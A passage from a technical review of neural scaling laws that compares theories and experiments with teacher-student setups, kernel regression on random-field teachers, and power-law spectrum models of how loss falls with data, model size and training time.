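A joint fit recovered all the parameters almost exactly. Czech and colleagues also made the fit more stable by solving for L∞, A and B with ordinary least squares, which works because the formula is linear in them once α_N and α_D are fixed. The optimiser then searches over only the two exponents instead of all five parameters.

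The two recommendations differ because they are based on different kinds of data. Czech and colleagues generated their losses from the joint formula, so the joint fit was guaranteed to have the right form. The particle-physics guide used losses from trained networks, which follow the formula only approximately. An experimenter can't know in advance how good the approximation is, and fitting both ways takes little compute once the runs exist.

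Both frontier methods measure α_N only indirectly. If the frontier loss above the floor falls as C^(−g) and the best student size grows as C^a, the joint formula implies α_N = g/a and α_D = g/(1 − a). When α_N and α_D both equal 4/d, a is 1/2 and g is 2/d, so mistaking g for α_N would double the inferred dimension. The simplest way to measure α_N is to take the loss at which each student's curve from the first method flattens as its data grow, and plot those losses against N.

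### Error bars and the number of decades

The usual error estimate for a slope assumes that the fitted form is correct and that the points deviate from it only through random scatter. In the worked example, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.03 to 0.36, which excludes the true value of 0.5 even though the data contain no noise.

Most recent papers estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the curve to many altered copies of the data and reports the spread of the results. One version draws sizes and seeds at random with replacement. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* notes that this exaggerates the uncertainty when the sizes form a planned grid, because copies that happen to omit the largest models lose the best evidence about the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this by keeping every size and randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from the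 fitted curve, 4,000 times per fit, but neither version can detect that the formula being fitted is wrong.

Random scatter also determines how wide a range of sizes an experiment needs. For K sizes spaced evenly on the log axis over R decades (factors of ten), the standard error of the exponent is

(σ/R) · √(12(K − 1) / (K(K + 1))),

where σ is the scatter in log₁₀ L at each size. Adding sizes helps surprisingly little. Going from two sizes to ten reduces the error by 30%, while doubling R halves it. Lourie and colleagues likewise argue for a few well-separated sizes over many close ones, and in a case study they used three, two to fit the law and one to check it.

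Suppose that two theories count as distinguishable when their exponents differ by four standard errors. With five sizes and a floor of zero, the range needed is:

| Exponents to tell apart | Difference in α_N | Decades of N, 5% scatter | Decades of N, 1% scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/d for d = 4 and d = 5 | 0.200 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4/d and 2/d, both for d = 20 | 0.100 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4/d for d = 10 and d = 11 | 0.036 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
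| 4/d for d = 19 and d = 20 | 0.011 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

Averaging the loss over nine seeds at each size reduces its scatter by a factor of three. Sharma and Kaplan's students spanned a little under one decade in size. Over that range, distinguishing 4/d from 2/d in 20 dimensions requires scatter in the averaged loss of about 4% or less, and distinguishing 10 dimensions from 11 requires about 1.5%. Their evidence for the theory therefore comes mostly from the trend across 18 teachers and much less from any single exponent.

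The table covers only random errors. Lourie and colleagues note that the sizes at the ends of the range have the most influence on a fitted line, while an error at the middle size does not change the slope. Undertraining usually affects the largest students most, so it distorts the slope especially strongly, and running more seeds will not remove this error.

Widening the range of student sizes reduces the effect of both kinds of error on the exponent, but it also requires a larger teacher. If the range covers three decades starting at 1,000 parameters, the largest student has a million. Keeping the teacher about 40 times larger than that, as in Sharma and Kaplan's experiment, would take about 40 million parameters.

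## Teachers with controlled smoothness and locality

The prediction 4/d assumes that the teacher is smooth enough for a plane to fit it well within each cell. A rougher teacher has a smaller exponent in the same number of dimensions, and a teacher whose inputs interact only in small groups can have a larger one. Experimenters have little direct control over either property when the teacher is a random network. They can set both in advance by using random functions drawn from a known distribution, and theorists can calculate the exponent if the student uses kernel regression.

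### Random fields and kernel students

A Gaussian random field is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function K_T(r) gives the covariance between the values at two points a distance r apart. To use a field as a teacher, the experimenter draws the inputs, computes K_T for every pair of them, and draws all the labels at once from the normal distribution with those covariances. The choice of K_T determines how smooth the teacher is.

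The smoothness exponent h is the power of the first term in the expansion of K_T near r = 0 that is not an even power of r. Even powers don't affect h because they are perfectly smooth at r = 0. The Laplace covariance e^(−r/σ) is about 1 − r/σ at short distance, so h = 1, and the field is continuous but jagged, like a graph of share prices. The Gaussian covariance e^(−r²/2σ²) contains only even powers, so its h is infinite. The Matérn family covers the values in between. Spigler and colleagues show that a field has at least n derivatives (in an average sense) if h is greater than 2n.

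The student has its own covariance, K_S, with exponent h_S. It predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of K_S between that input and each training input, with weights chosen to match every training label exactly. The weights come from solving one system of linear equations, so there is no risk of stopping training too early. Geostatisticians developed the same method under the name kriging. The prediction is the best guess under the assumption that the labels come from a field with covariance K_S. If K_S equals K_T, that assumption is correct and no other method has a lower expected squared error.

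### The exponent for kernel regression

Spigler and colleagues derived the dataset-size exponent for any combination of the two smoothness exponents:

α_D = min(h_T, 2(d + h_S)) / d.

In six dimensions, this gives very different learning curves for different fields:

| Teacher | Student | α_D | Value at d = 6 | Fall in loss from 10× more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | 1/d | 0.17 | 32% |
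| Laplace | Gaussian | 1/d | 0.17 | 32% |
| Gaussian | Laplace | 2 + 2/d | 2.33 | 215-fold |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | infinite | none | faster than any power law |

The inputs have the same dimension in all four rows, so dimension alone can't determine the exponent.

The student's smoothness affects the exponent only when the teacher is very smooth. In six dimensions, a Laplace student limits the exponent only if h_T is above 14, meaning the teacher has about seven derivatives. Below that, a better-matched student lowers the error but leaves the exponent at h_T/d.

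Because d is in the denominator, a teacher must become smoother as the dimension grows to keep the exponent the same. An exponent of 0.5 in 20 dimensions requires h_T = 10, or about five derivatives. This is consistent with theorems that guarantee an exponent of 1/2 for some kernel methods in any dimension, because those theorems assume that the teacher belongs to the space of functions associated with the student's kernel. Spigler and colleagues point out that a Gaussian field satisfies this assumption only if h_T > d + h_S, so the theorems require at least d/2 derivatives.

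### The proof on a lattice

The proof places the D training inputs on a regular grid in a cube, with spacing δ proportional to D^(−1/d). The functions are periodic, so each is a sum of waves. The power of a field with smoothness exponent h falls with frequency w as w^(−(d+h)), so a rougher field has more of its variation in high-frequency waves.

A grid of spacing δ can distinguish waves only up to a frequency of about 1/δ. Every faster wave takes the same values at the grid points as some slower one. For each slow wave, the labels therefore reveal only the sum of its amplitude and the amplitudes of all the fast waves that look like it. The student has to divide this sum between them, and it does so in proportion to the power of each wave in its own covariance. Nearly everything goes to the slow wave, which causes two errors:

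1. The student misses the teacher's fast waves and adds their amplitudes to the slow ones. This adds a squared error of about δ^(d+h_T) for each slow wave. There are about δ^(−d) slow waves, so the total is δ^(h_T).
2. The student wrongly assigns a small part of each slow wave to the fast ones. That part is proportional to δ^(d+h_S), so the squared error is proportional to δ^(2(d+h_S)).

The error with the smaller power of δ dominates when the grid is fine. Substituting D^(−1/d) for δ gives the formula.

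### Simulations with random inputs

Because real training inputs do not lie on a grid, Spigler and colleagues drew inputs at random from spheres of various dimensions and trained Laplace students on Laplace and Gaussian teachers. As the training sets grew, the fitted exponents approached the predicted 1/d for Laplace teachers and 2 + 2/d for Gaussian teachers. They explain this by the error's dependence on the distance between neighbouring examples, which shrinks as D^(−1/d) for random points as well as for a grid. For random inputs, the formula is proved only in one dimension and is a conjecture in higher dimensions.

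In high dimensions the power law takes longer to appear. The distance between nearest neighbours followed D^(−1/d) cleanly only for thousands of points, and Spigler and colleagues fitted it from about 6,000 upwards. The width σ of the covariance also affected how soon the learning curve reached its final slope. Setting σ equal to d worked better than fixing it at 10, although both seemed to lead to the same exponent. An experimenter who fits only small training sets could easily measure the wrong exponent.

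They also varied the smoothness directly, using Matérn teachers on a circle. With d = 1 and a Laplace student, the formula gives α_D = min(h_T, 4), and the simulations agreed with it. The limit is 4 because a Laplace student in one dimension joins neighbouring examples with nearly straight lines, and the earlier argument gives straight-line fits an exponent of 4/d however smooth the teacher is. A teacher with h_T below 4 is too rough for straight-line fits to reach that exponent.

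### Is the exponent for random ReLU teachers 3/d or 4/d?

The theorem also applies to random networks if they are wide enough. As the hidden layers grow, the outputs of a random network at any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and the network becomes a Gaussian random field. For one hidden layer of ReLU units and two inputs at an angle θ, the covariance is proportional to

sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ = π − πθ²/2 + θ³/3 − …

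The first term that is not an even power is θ³, so h_T = 3. A very wide student that trains all its weights is also a kernel method. Its kernel, the tangent kernel, has an additional term proportional to π − θ, which comes from the jump in the slope of the ReLU, so h_S = 1. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) quote both values in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*.

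Putting them into the formula gives

α_D = min(3, 2(d + 1)) / d = 3/d,

because 2(d + 1) is at least 4. This is a deduction from the theorem, which Spigler and colleagues tested on random fields and not on networks. It predicts a smaller exponent than 4/d for the kind of teacher that Sharma and Kaplan used. With nine inputs, halving the loss would take 8 times as much data instead of 4.8 times. An experimenter who converted the exponent to a dimension with d = 4/α_D would get 12.

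A better student would not help if the teacher were infinitely wide. In *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022) derive 3/d, where d is the input dimension, as the largest exponent any learning method can reach. They argue that the ideal student for a Gaussian field is kernel regression with the field's own covariance, and that student already has the exponent h_T/d. They state the result for convolutional networks, but the argument also applies to fully connected ones.

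The 3 has a geometric explanation. Along a straight line through the input space, each ReLU unit in the teacher's hidden layer bends the output slightly at one point. These many small random bends add up, so the slope changes like a random walk, by an amount proportional to √s over a distance s. A straight-line fit over that distance has an error of about s × √s and a squared error proportional to s³. The argument for s⁴ assumes a bounded second derivative, which this teacher does not have.

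A teacher of finite width has the same problem. It consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and a student with a fixed set of small cells makes errors only in cells that contain a crease. Halving the side of the cells halves the share of cells with a crease and divides the squared error inside them by four, so the loss falls by a factor of eight, which is again s³.

Feature learning could change this, because a trained ReLU student can move its creases to match the teacher's and need not use parameters on regions where the teacher is flat. If the teacher has only a few creases, the student might eventually match them all. If the teacher has many more than the student, the student can match only the most important ones, and it is unclear whether that would raise the exponent as far as 4/d.

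The published measurements can distinguish 3/d from 4/d. The exponents in the table are calculated from Sharma and Kaplan's values of 4/α_N for squared error. The theorem is about scaling with the amount of data, but the crease argument applies to scaling with model size, and the two exponents are equal in the linear model of Bahri and colleagues. The third column uses k − 1 because the teachers had no biases, which effectively removes one dimension.

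| Live inputs k | 3/k | 3/(k − 1) | 4/k | Measured α_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The measured exponents are 39% to 76% above 3/k, which is too much for random error. The dimension measured inside the students doesn't fit a 3/d law either, because it was close to 4/α_N rather than 3/α_N. Bahri and colleagues' dataset-size exponents also followed 4/d for two to nine inputs.

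Trained networks of moderate size do better than the kernel calculation suggests, at least over the ranges tested. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the limit of very large D. With nine inputs, a thousand times more data reduces the distance between neighbouring examples only by a factor of about two. At that spacing, the smooth part of the teacher may still contribute most of the error. Alternatively, feature learning may explain why the networks do better.

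A direct test would train a kernel student and an ordinary network on the same examples from the same teacher, and repeat this with wider teachers. Four inputs would work well, because 3/d and 4/d are then 0.75 and 1 and the spacing shrinks quickly. The teachers should have biases, since without them 3/(k − 1) also equals 1. If the kernel student gave 3/d and the network 4/d, feature learning would explain the larger exponent. If both gave 4/d at first and 3/d later, the limited range would explain it.

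### Sums of local functions

Favero and colleagues used the same approach to study teachers in which only nearby input components interact. The input is a sequence of d numbers. Their teacher is a sum of random functions of patches of t neighbouring numbers, and the student is a kernel method built from patches of length s. This student is equivalent to a very wide convolutional network with one hidden layer and filters of length s.

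If t is at most s, the exponent is

α_D = h_T / s,

as long as h_T is at most 2(h_S + s). The input dimension d does not appear. With h_T = 1 and nine inputs, a student with patches of three needs 8 times as much data to halve its loss. A student that treats all nine inputs as one patch needs 512 times as much. If s is smaller than t, the student can't represent the teacher, and its loss levels off above zero.

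The exponent depends on the student's patch length s and not on the teacher's patch length t. As in the lattice proof, D examples let the student learn roughly its first D waves. The student's waves are defined on patches of length s, and the number of them with frequency below w grows as w^s, so the student learns frequencies up to about D^(1/s). The loss is the teacher's power above that frequency. Power above w falls as w^(−h_T) for any t, because a smaller t means that fewer waves contribute to the teacher but each contributes more, and the two effects cancel.

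The student would do better if it ignored the waves that the teacher doesn't contain. A kernel student of this kind can't, because its kernel fixes the order in which it learns waves before it receives any labels. It therefore uses most of its examples to learn that irrelevant waves have zero amplitude. Networks that learn features don't have this restriction. Sharma and Kaplan's fully connected students had an exponent of 1.5 on a sum of three functions with three inputs each. By comparison, a fully connected kernel student would have an exponent of 3/9, or 0.33, on a ReLU teacher with the same nine inputs.

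Convolutional networks also share weights, applying the same filters at every position. Favero and colleagues compared students with and without weight sharing on a teacher that uses the same function everywhere. A student without sharing has to learn this function separately at each position, which multiplies the number of examples it needs by the number of patches. With nine inputs and nine overlapping patches, it needs nine times as many examples. This factor is the same at every dataset size, so the learning curve shifts sideways on a log-log plot without changing slope. When Favero and colleagues divided D by the number of patches, the curves for the two kinds of student coincided.

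Weight sharing can also be harmful. If the teacher has a different function at each position, a student with shared weights can't represent it, and in the simulations the student's error did not fall with more data.

The simulations used training sets of 128 to 8,192 examples and averaged over 128 random teachers. Most teachers had Laplace covariances, for which the predicted exponent is 1/s. The measured exponents agreed with this prediction and did not change with the input dimension. They were also the same for the tangent kernels of convolutional networks, including kernels computed numerically from random networks about a million units wide. The predictions held from a few hundred examples onwards, so the small patches seem to avoid the slow convergence that affects high-dimensional fields.

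The derivation relies on methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous when the student fits every label exactly. Favero and colleagues proved a result for students with a ridge (a penalty on large weights) that shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof also assumes that the student's waves behave statistically like normal random variables. It gives an exponent of γh_T/(h_S + s), where the ridge falls as D^(−γ) and γ is below 1/2. For h_T = h_S = 1 and s = 3, this exponent is less than 0.125, compared with 0.33 without a ridge. It too depends on s and not on d or t.

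### Hierarchical teachers

Deep convolutional networks combine small patches into larger ones, layer by layer. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out how this affects a kernel student. They considered very wide networks with non-overlapping patches, in which each unit in a higher layer covers several neighbouring patches from the layer below.

The kernel of such a network favours waves that involve only a small group of adjacent inputs, and the student learns them before equally fast waves that involve the whole input. As a result, a deep student can partly adapt to a local teacher without being given the right patch size. In the notation used here, a teacher that depends on a patch of dimension t has the exponent

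α_D = h_T(h_S + d) / ((h_S + t)d).

For h_T = h_S = 1, d = 8 and t = 2, this gives 0.375. A student with patches of the right size would have an exponent of 0.5, and a fully connected kernel student only 0.125. When d is very large, the exponent approaches h_T/(h_S + t), which is well above zero. However, the preference is built into the architecture and helps only if the relevant inputs are next to each other.

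Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula with a student of depth four and teachers of depths two, three and four. The student learned the two shallower teachers well, which depend only on parts of the input. With the deepest teacher, which depends on the whole input, the student's exponent fell to h_T/d.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that when the teacher is a deep convolutional network, no method can have an exponent above 3/d, where d is the dimension of the whole input. This limit applies even to a deep convolutional student, which has the same hierarchical structure as the teacher. The shared structure does not help because each patch passes a very large number of random features to the next layer, and the final output can depend on all of them in a generic way. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that such teachers are poor models of tasks that networks learn well.

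A more restrictive hierarchy passes on only a few numbers, as in the function g(h₁(x₁), h₂(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the two halves of the input and h₁ and h₂ each return a single number. Statistical results show that it is possible to learn such functions efficiently, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent will do so. Cagnetta and colleagues report that in preliminary work, a convolutional kernel student did not learn them efficiently. The results on step-by-step formulas in *Precision Machine Learning* suggest that networks that learn features may be able to learn them efficiently.

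One can also build a hierarchy into the inputs. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, generates data with simple probabilistic grammars, which expand a symbol into smaller symbols by random rules until the sequence is complete. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, can learn these grammars from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the length of the data, rather than exponentially as for a generic function.

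### Data with a fractal dimension

The dimension of the data can be a fractal dimension instead of a number of coordinates. In percolation, each site of a lattice is occupied at random, and neighbouring occupied sites join into clusters. At a critical density of occupied sites, the clusters are fractals, with holes and branches at every scale. In lattices of six or more dimensions, the number of cluster sites within a distance R of a point on a critical cluster grows as R⁴, so the fractal dimension is 4.

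A random tree gives a convenient approximation. Each node has one child on average, and each child's position is its parent's plus a random step of fixed typical length. A tree with n nodes extends for about √n generations. The path to a distant node is therefore a random walk of about √n steps, which covers a distance of about n^(1/4). So n grows as the fourth power of the distance, giving the tree a fractal dimension of 4. This dimension stays the same in any space with enough coordinates.

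A first test of such data used the simplest student, which copies the label of the nearest training example. Its predicted exponent is 2/d, which is 0.5 for d = 4. With a linear teacher, the measured exponent was 0.49 and did not depend on the number of coordinates.

Neural network students did not match the theory as well. With random ReLU teachers and d = 4, the predicted exponent of 4/d is 1, but fitted exponents were about 0.7 in one set of runs and 0.5 in another, despite extensive tuning. Estimates of the dimension were also noisy. Some methods gave estimates that approached 4, but the estimate from the trained students' activations did not. Deeper and therefore more nonlinear teachers produced the expected slope, but only over a factor of two in scale. Teachers made of random low-frequency waves produced it over a factor of ten, from about 1,000 to 10,000, but not beyond.

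Smoothness may explain part of this. A ReLU teacher with h_T = 3 would give an exponent of 3/4, close to the measured 0.7, and the teachers made of waves have no creases to lower the exponent. But the kernel calculation does not explain the 0.5, and the teachers made of waves were also harder for the students to learn, so poor optimisation could produce the same results. Running kernel regression on the same data would help separate the two explanations, because it has no training run that could stop too early.

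## Teachers with power-law structure

Some theories derive scaling exponents from an assumed power law in the data or the teacher, whereas theories based on dimension and smoothness derive them from the geometry of the inputs. In the power-law theories, the teacher is a sum of many features, and the contribution of the k-th feature falls as a power of k. A student with limited size, data or training time learns roughly the features that contribute most, and its loss comes from the rest.

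This kind of simulation tests the calculation, but it can't show whether real tasks consist of such a list unless the experiment includes real data. A power law in the loss may also have other sources, since Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling on data without a power law.

### Linear students

Bahri and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the teacher and student are both linear. The teacher's weights on its fixed features are independent normal draws with the same variance. The paper orders the features by their variance over the inputs and assumes that these variances, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, follow a power law, with the i-th equal to i^(−(1+a)). Because the weights are similar in size, the i-th feature contributes a share of the teacher's variance proportional to its eigenvalue.

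Suppose that D examples teach the student the first D features and nothing else. The loss is then the variance of all the remaining features:

L(D) ∝ Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+a)) ≈ D^(−a)/a.

The exponent is α_D = a. In practice, D random examples let the student partly learn many features, so the cut-off is not sharp. Bahri and colleagues used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to show that the exponent is still a.

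The exponent for model size is the same, α_N = a, because parameters and data play symmetric roles. D examples determine the teacher's weights along D directions in feature space, and a student with N parameters can represent N directions. In both cases the loss comes from the part of the teacher that lies outside a random set of directions, and exchanging random examples for random features turns one loss formula into the other. For linear students the symmetry also holds outside the power-law range. Nobody has proved it for networks that learn features, although the random-teacher experiments gave about 4/d for both exponents.

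The spectrum also links this theory to dimension. The i-th wave in d dimensions has a frequency of about i^(1/d), so for a random field with smoothness exponent h, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+h/d)). This gives a = h/d, the exponent Spigler and colleagues derived for a student matched to its teacher. Bahri and colleagues cite a more general theorem, under which a kernel with t continuous derivatives has eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). This is only a bound, and they assume typical kernels come close to it. A spectrum can also follow a power law for reasons unrelated to dimension, so the spectral theory covers more cases.

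To test the relation between spectrum and exponent, they passed MNIST digits through random ReLU networks and used the outputs as features. They shrank the images by averaging blocks of pixels (pooling) to get several spectra. They trained linear students on random linear teachers, and both exponents followed the measured value of a. The test could have failed if the spectrum of real images had not been a power law, or if the calculation, which treats the features as normally distributed, had given the wrong exponent. But the teacher's weights were random and of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show how the labels of real tasks depend on the features.

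### Finite spectra

Bahri and colleagues let either N or D go to infinity in each calculation. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, keep both finite, along with the number of latent features that generate the data. With suitable regularisation, it is best to increase N and D in proportion, because each extra example can teach the student about one more latent feature, which takes one more parameter to store.

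They also show that the loss does not follow a power law if all the latent features vary equally, so that the spectrum is flat. Linear regression directly on the inputs also fails to reproduce the observed behaviour, even when the data have a power-law spectrum, because it can't have more parameters than input dimensions (784 for MNIST). A nonlinear random network can produce any number of features, and its main role in the theory is to extend the power law of the inputs to these additional features. The power law in the loss appears without training the network's hidden layers, so it is not evidence that a network has learned good features.

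The scaling law breaks down when N or D exceeds the number of latent features, and Maloney and colleagues find that performance then plateaus. The number of latent features therefore limits a scan much as the size of a random teacher does. They confirmed their formula in simulations on both sides of the breakdown. Because the simulated data came from their model, the simulations test the random-matrix algebra but not whether the model describes real data.

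### Adding training time

These calculations assume that the student has found its best weights. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* adds training time and allows the teacher's weights to vary in size. The k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−q), and the k-th feature contributes a share of the teacher's variance proportional to k^(−(1+a)). Equal teacher weights correspond to q = 1 + a. When only one resource is scarce, the exponents are:

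| Scarce resource | Exponent | Value for a = 0.5, q = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | min(a, 2q) | 0.5 |
| Dataset size | min(a, 2q) | 0.5 |
| Training steps | a/q | 0.4 |

The exponent for training steps differs because gradient descent learns only about T^(1/q) features in T steps, which leaves a variance proportional to T^(−a/q). Substituting a = h_T/d and q = 1 + h_S/d into min(a, 2q) gives min(h_T, 2(d + h_S))/d, the kernel result of Spigler and colleagues.

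Because the exponents differ, the number of steps and the student's size should grow at different rates as compute increases. If compute C is proportional to N · T and a is below 2q, the number of steps should grow as C^(q/(1+q)) and the student's size as C^(1/(1+q)). The loss then falls as C^(−a/(1+q)). With q = 2, a tenfold increase in compute calls for 4.6 times as many steps and a student 2.2 times as large.

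Simulations with the values in the table agreed with all three exponents. The simulated features and teacher followed the assumed power laws exactly, so this again tested the algebra, including approximations that are exact only for very large systems. A second experiment used inputs and labels that were not generated from the theory. It trained networks to separate animals from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The estimated exponents were q = 2.0, from the spectrum of the network's tangent kernel, and a = 0.15, from how the labels were spread over the features. The predicted exponent in compute is therefore 0.15/3 = 0.05, and linearised networks, which keep their initial features, followed it closely. Ordinary networks of the same design improved faster with compute. The power laws therefore held on this task, but the assumption of fixed features failed for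 ordinary networks.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, extend the theory to training on a fixed dataset with weight decay and random noise in the weight updates. Each feature follows its own equation and interacts with the others only through a few quantities that describe the whole system. In their calculations with noisy updates, the test loss falls and then rises because random fluctuations in the weights build up. An experimenter measuring α_D with such training needs to choose a stopping time for each dataset size, or the rise in loss will distort the slope.

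### Learning the teacher one neuron at a time

A linear student picks up features gradually, but a network that learns features can acquire them abruptly and still have a total loss that follows a smooth power law. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a teacher with one hidden layer. The teacher's neurons respond to perpendicular directions in the input space, and the k-th neuron has an output weight of k^(−b). The inputs are independent normal draws, so their spectrum is flat and the power law comes entirely from the teacher. Both layers of the student train at once on fresh examples.

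Consider a single teacher neuron with weight w and a student neuron that points in a random direction. Let u be the squared cosine of the angle between them, which starts at about 1/d for d inputs. For the activation function in their main example, a fourth-degree polynomial, u grows at a rate of 8wu² while it is small. The solution is

u(t) = 1 / (1/u₀ − 8wt),

which stays close to its starting value u₀ for a long time and then shoots up as t approaches 1/(8wu₀). With 2,048 inputs, u is about 0.0005 at the start, 0.001 halfway to the critical time, 0.005 at 90% of it and 0.05 at 99%. Once the student neuron has matched the teacher neuron, that part of the error disappears and no longer attracts other student neurons. The loss drops by an amount proportional to w².

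The critical time is inversely proportional to w, so the student learns the k-th neuron at a time proportional to k^b. At time t it has learned about K = t^(1/b) neurons, and the loss is the sum of the steps still to come:

L(t) ∝ Σ_{k>K} k^(−2b) ∝ K^(1−2b) = t^(−(2b−1)/b).

The steps blend together because later ones are more closely spaced on a logarithmic time axis. For b = 1, the second neuron takes twice as long to learn as the first, but the 101st takes only 1% longer than the 100th. This is one explanation for how individual skills could appear suddenly while a network's overall loss improves steadily.

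The sum converges only if b > 1/2. A student with K neurons can learn about K teacher neurons, up to logarithmic factors, so its loss levels off at K^(1−2b). Each neuron has the same number of weights, so the model-size exponent is α_N = 2b − 1.

The exponent in the number of examples depends on the learning rate. To learn a teacher neuron with weight w, the student needs a learning rate proportional to w or smaller, or noise from individual examples will swamp the signal. With b = 1 and a student of 100 neurons, a learning rate small enough for the 100th neuron is ten times smaller than the tenth requires, so the student learns the first ten neurons ten times more slowly than necessary. In this run, the loss falls with exponent (2b − 1)/b = 1. If the experimenter instead tunes the learning rate for each run length, the loss falls with exponent (2b − 1)/(2b) = 1/2. This exponent is smaller,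 but the tuned losses are lower at every run length except the longest, where the two curves meet.

Ren and colleagues simulated a teacher with 1,024 neurons, 2,048 inputs and b = 0.8. The predicted exponent in compute is (2b − 1)/(1 + b) = 1/3, and the measured slope was slightly steeper. They attribute the difference to the finite number of teacher neurons. This is plausible, because a student that has learned 64 neurons would have about 19% less loss than with an infinite teacher, and one that has learned 256 would have about 44% less. Their proof covers only teachers whose number of neurons is a small power of d. With this much larger teacher, student neurons could have interfered with one another, and the simulation might have shown it. The simulation did not test the exponent in the number of examples, because it used the exact average gradient instead of gradients from samples.

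### How many neurons a dataset can support

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask how well any student could do with a given dataset, whatever its training method. "Extensive width" means that the teacher's number of hidden neurons M is comparable to the number of inputs d. The teacher again has perpendicular neurons with output weights w_k proportional to k^(−b), and the labels contain noise with variance σ². They find that the k-th neuron is learnable only if

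(D/d) · w_k² / (σ² + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. Here ε is the error of the best possible student, which appears next to the label noise because the part of the teacher that the student has not learned acts as additional noise.

For a fixed noise level, the number of learnable neurons K grows as (D/d)^(1/(2b)). Each of them adds an error of about d/D, the cost of estimating d weights from D examples. Each unlearnable neuron adds an error of about w_k². Both sums are of order K · d/D at most, which gives

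- α_D = 1 − 1/(2b) while K is still growing;
- α_D = 1 once K has reached M and more data only refines the neurons.

The exponent 1 − 1/(2b) equals the (2b − 1)/(2b) that Ren and colleagues derived for gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. This suggests that ordinary training can have the same exponent as the best possible method, although the thresholds may differ.

A student trained with Adam does best with about K neurons. If it has fewer, it misses teacher neurons that it could have learned, and its loss is the variance they contribute, so α_N = 2b − 1. If it has more, it uses the surplus neurons to fit noise. For b = 1, four times as much data doubles the best width and halves the loss. After the student has learned the whole teacher, halving the loss takes twice as much data and no extra neurons.

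The table shows this case for a teacher with 100 neurons, assuming the student copies the K strongest neurons perfectly. For the second column, we also assume label noise much larger than the student's remaining error.

| Neurons copied, K | Data needed, relative to K = 1 | Variance left | Exponent α_N since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | |
| 2 | 4 | 24% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 25 | 10% | 0.88 |
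| 10 | 100 | 5.2% | 1.01 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.4% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.6% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | |

The theoretical value of α_N is 1, but the local exponent equals 1 only around K = 10. The exponent is too low for smaller students because the sum in the loss is not yet close to its limiting form, and too high for larger students because the teacher has a finite number of neurons. A clean measurement would need a teacher with thousands of neurons.

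Nguyen and Barbier trained Adam students of 10 to 100 neurons on a teacher with 100 neurons, 200 inputs and b = 1. They report that the loss follows the predicted exponent of 1 up to the best width. Over much of that range, however, even a perfect student would show an exponent between 1.1 and 1.5, which is also what b = 1.2 would predict for a very large teacher. The evidence that a best width exists is more convincing, since a narrower student clearly beat a full-width one on the same data. Students near the predicted width also followed the two predicted slopes in D, except at the largest datasets, where about 5% of the neurons stayed unlearned and the slope fell below 1.

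The derivation of the threshold is heuristic. To check it, Nguyen and Barbier used a Monte Carlo method to sample weights that fit the data, and the errors agreed with theory. But they started the sampler with the K supposedly learnable neurons already equal to the teacher's, so the check confirms the error for a given K but doesn't test the value of K. They also assume that the teacher has a power law, by analogy with the spectra of natural images and the frequencies of words, but point out that neither directly measures the importance of features.

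The smaller exponent, α_D = 1 − 1/(2b), arises only with label noise. If σ² is zero, only ε remains in the threshold formula. Since ε is proportional to K^(1−2b), K then grows in proportion to D/d. The loss falls with α_D = 2b − 1, the same as α_N, as the symmetry between parameters and data would suggest. Nguyen and Barbier derive their exponents for fixed noise, so this goes beyond their result, but it implies that an experimenter with a noiseless teacher should not expect to measure 1 − 1/(2b).

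The exponent α_D also depends on the teacher's architecture. For a teacher with two hidden layers, they find that no student can learn anything until D is comparable to the number of first-layer weights. Beyond that point, the best possible error falls with α_D = 1, however the output weights decay. Power-law output weights therefore do not give an adjustable α_D in every network.

### Power-law inputs

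*Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2025) puts the power law in the inputs instead. The inputs are normally distributed, and the k-th eigenvalue of their covariance is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The teacher and student each have one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Only the student's hidden layer is trained, on one fresh example at a time.

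With a flat spectrum, the loss in this set-up goes through a plateau, where all the student's neurons look alike, and then falls exponentially. Distinct eigenvalues shorten the plateau. For a student and teacher with M neurons each and L distinct eigenvalues, the time to escape it grows roughly as M²/L when M and L are large. After the plateau, each input direction converges at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The sum of many exponentials with different rates is a power law in training time, with exponent a/(1 + a). This equals the exponent a/q from the linear theory when the teacher weights are equal.

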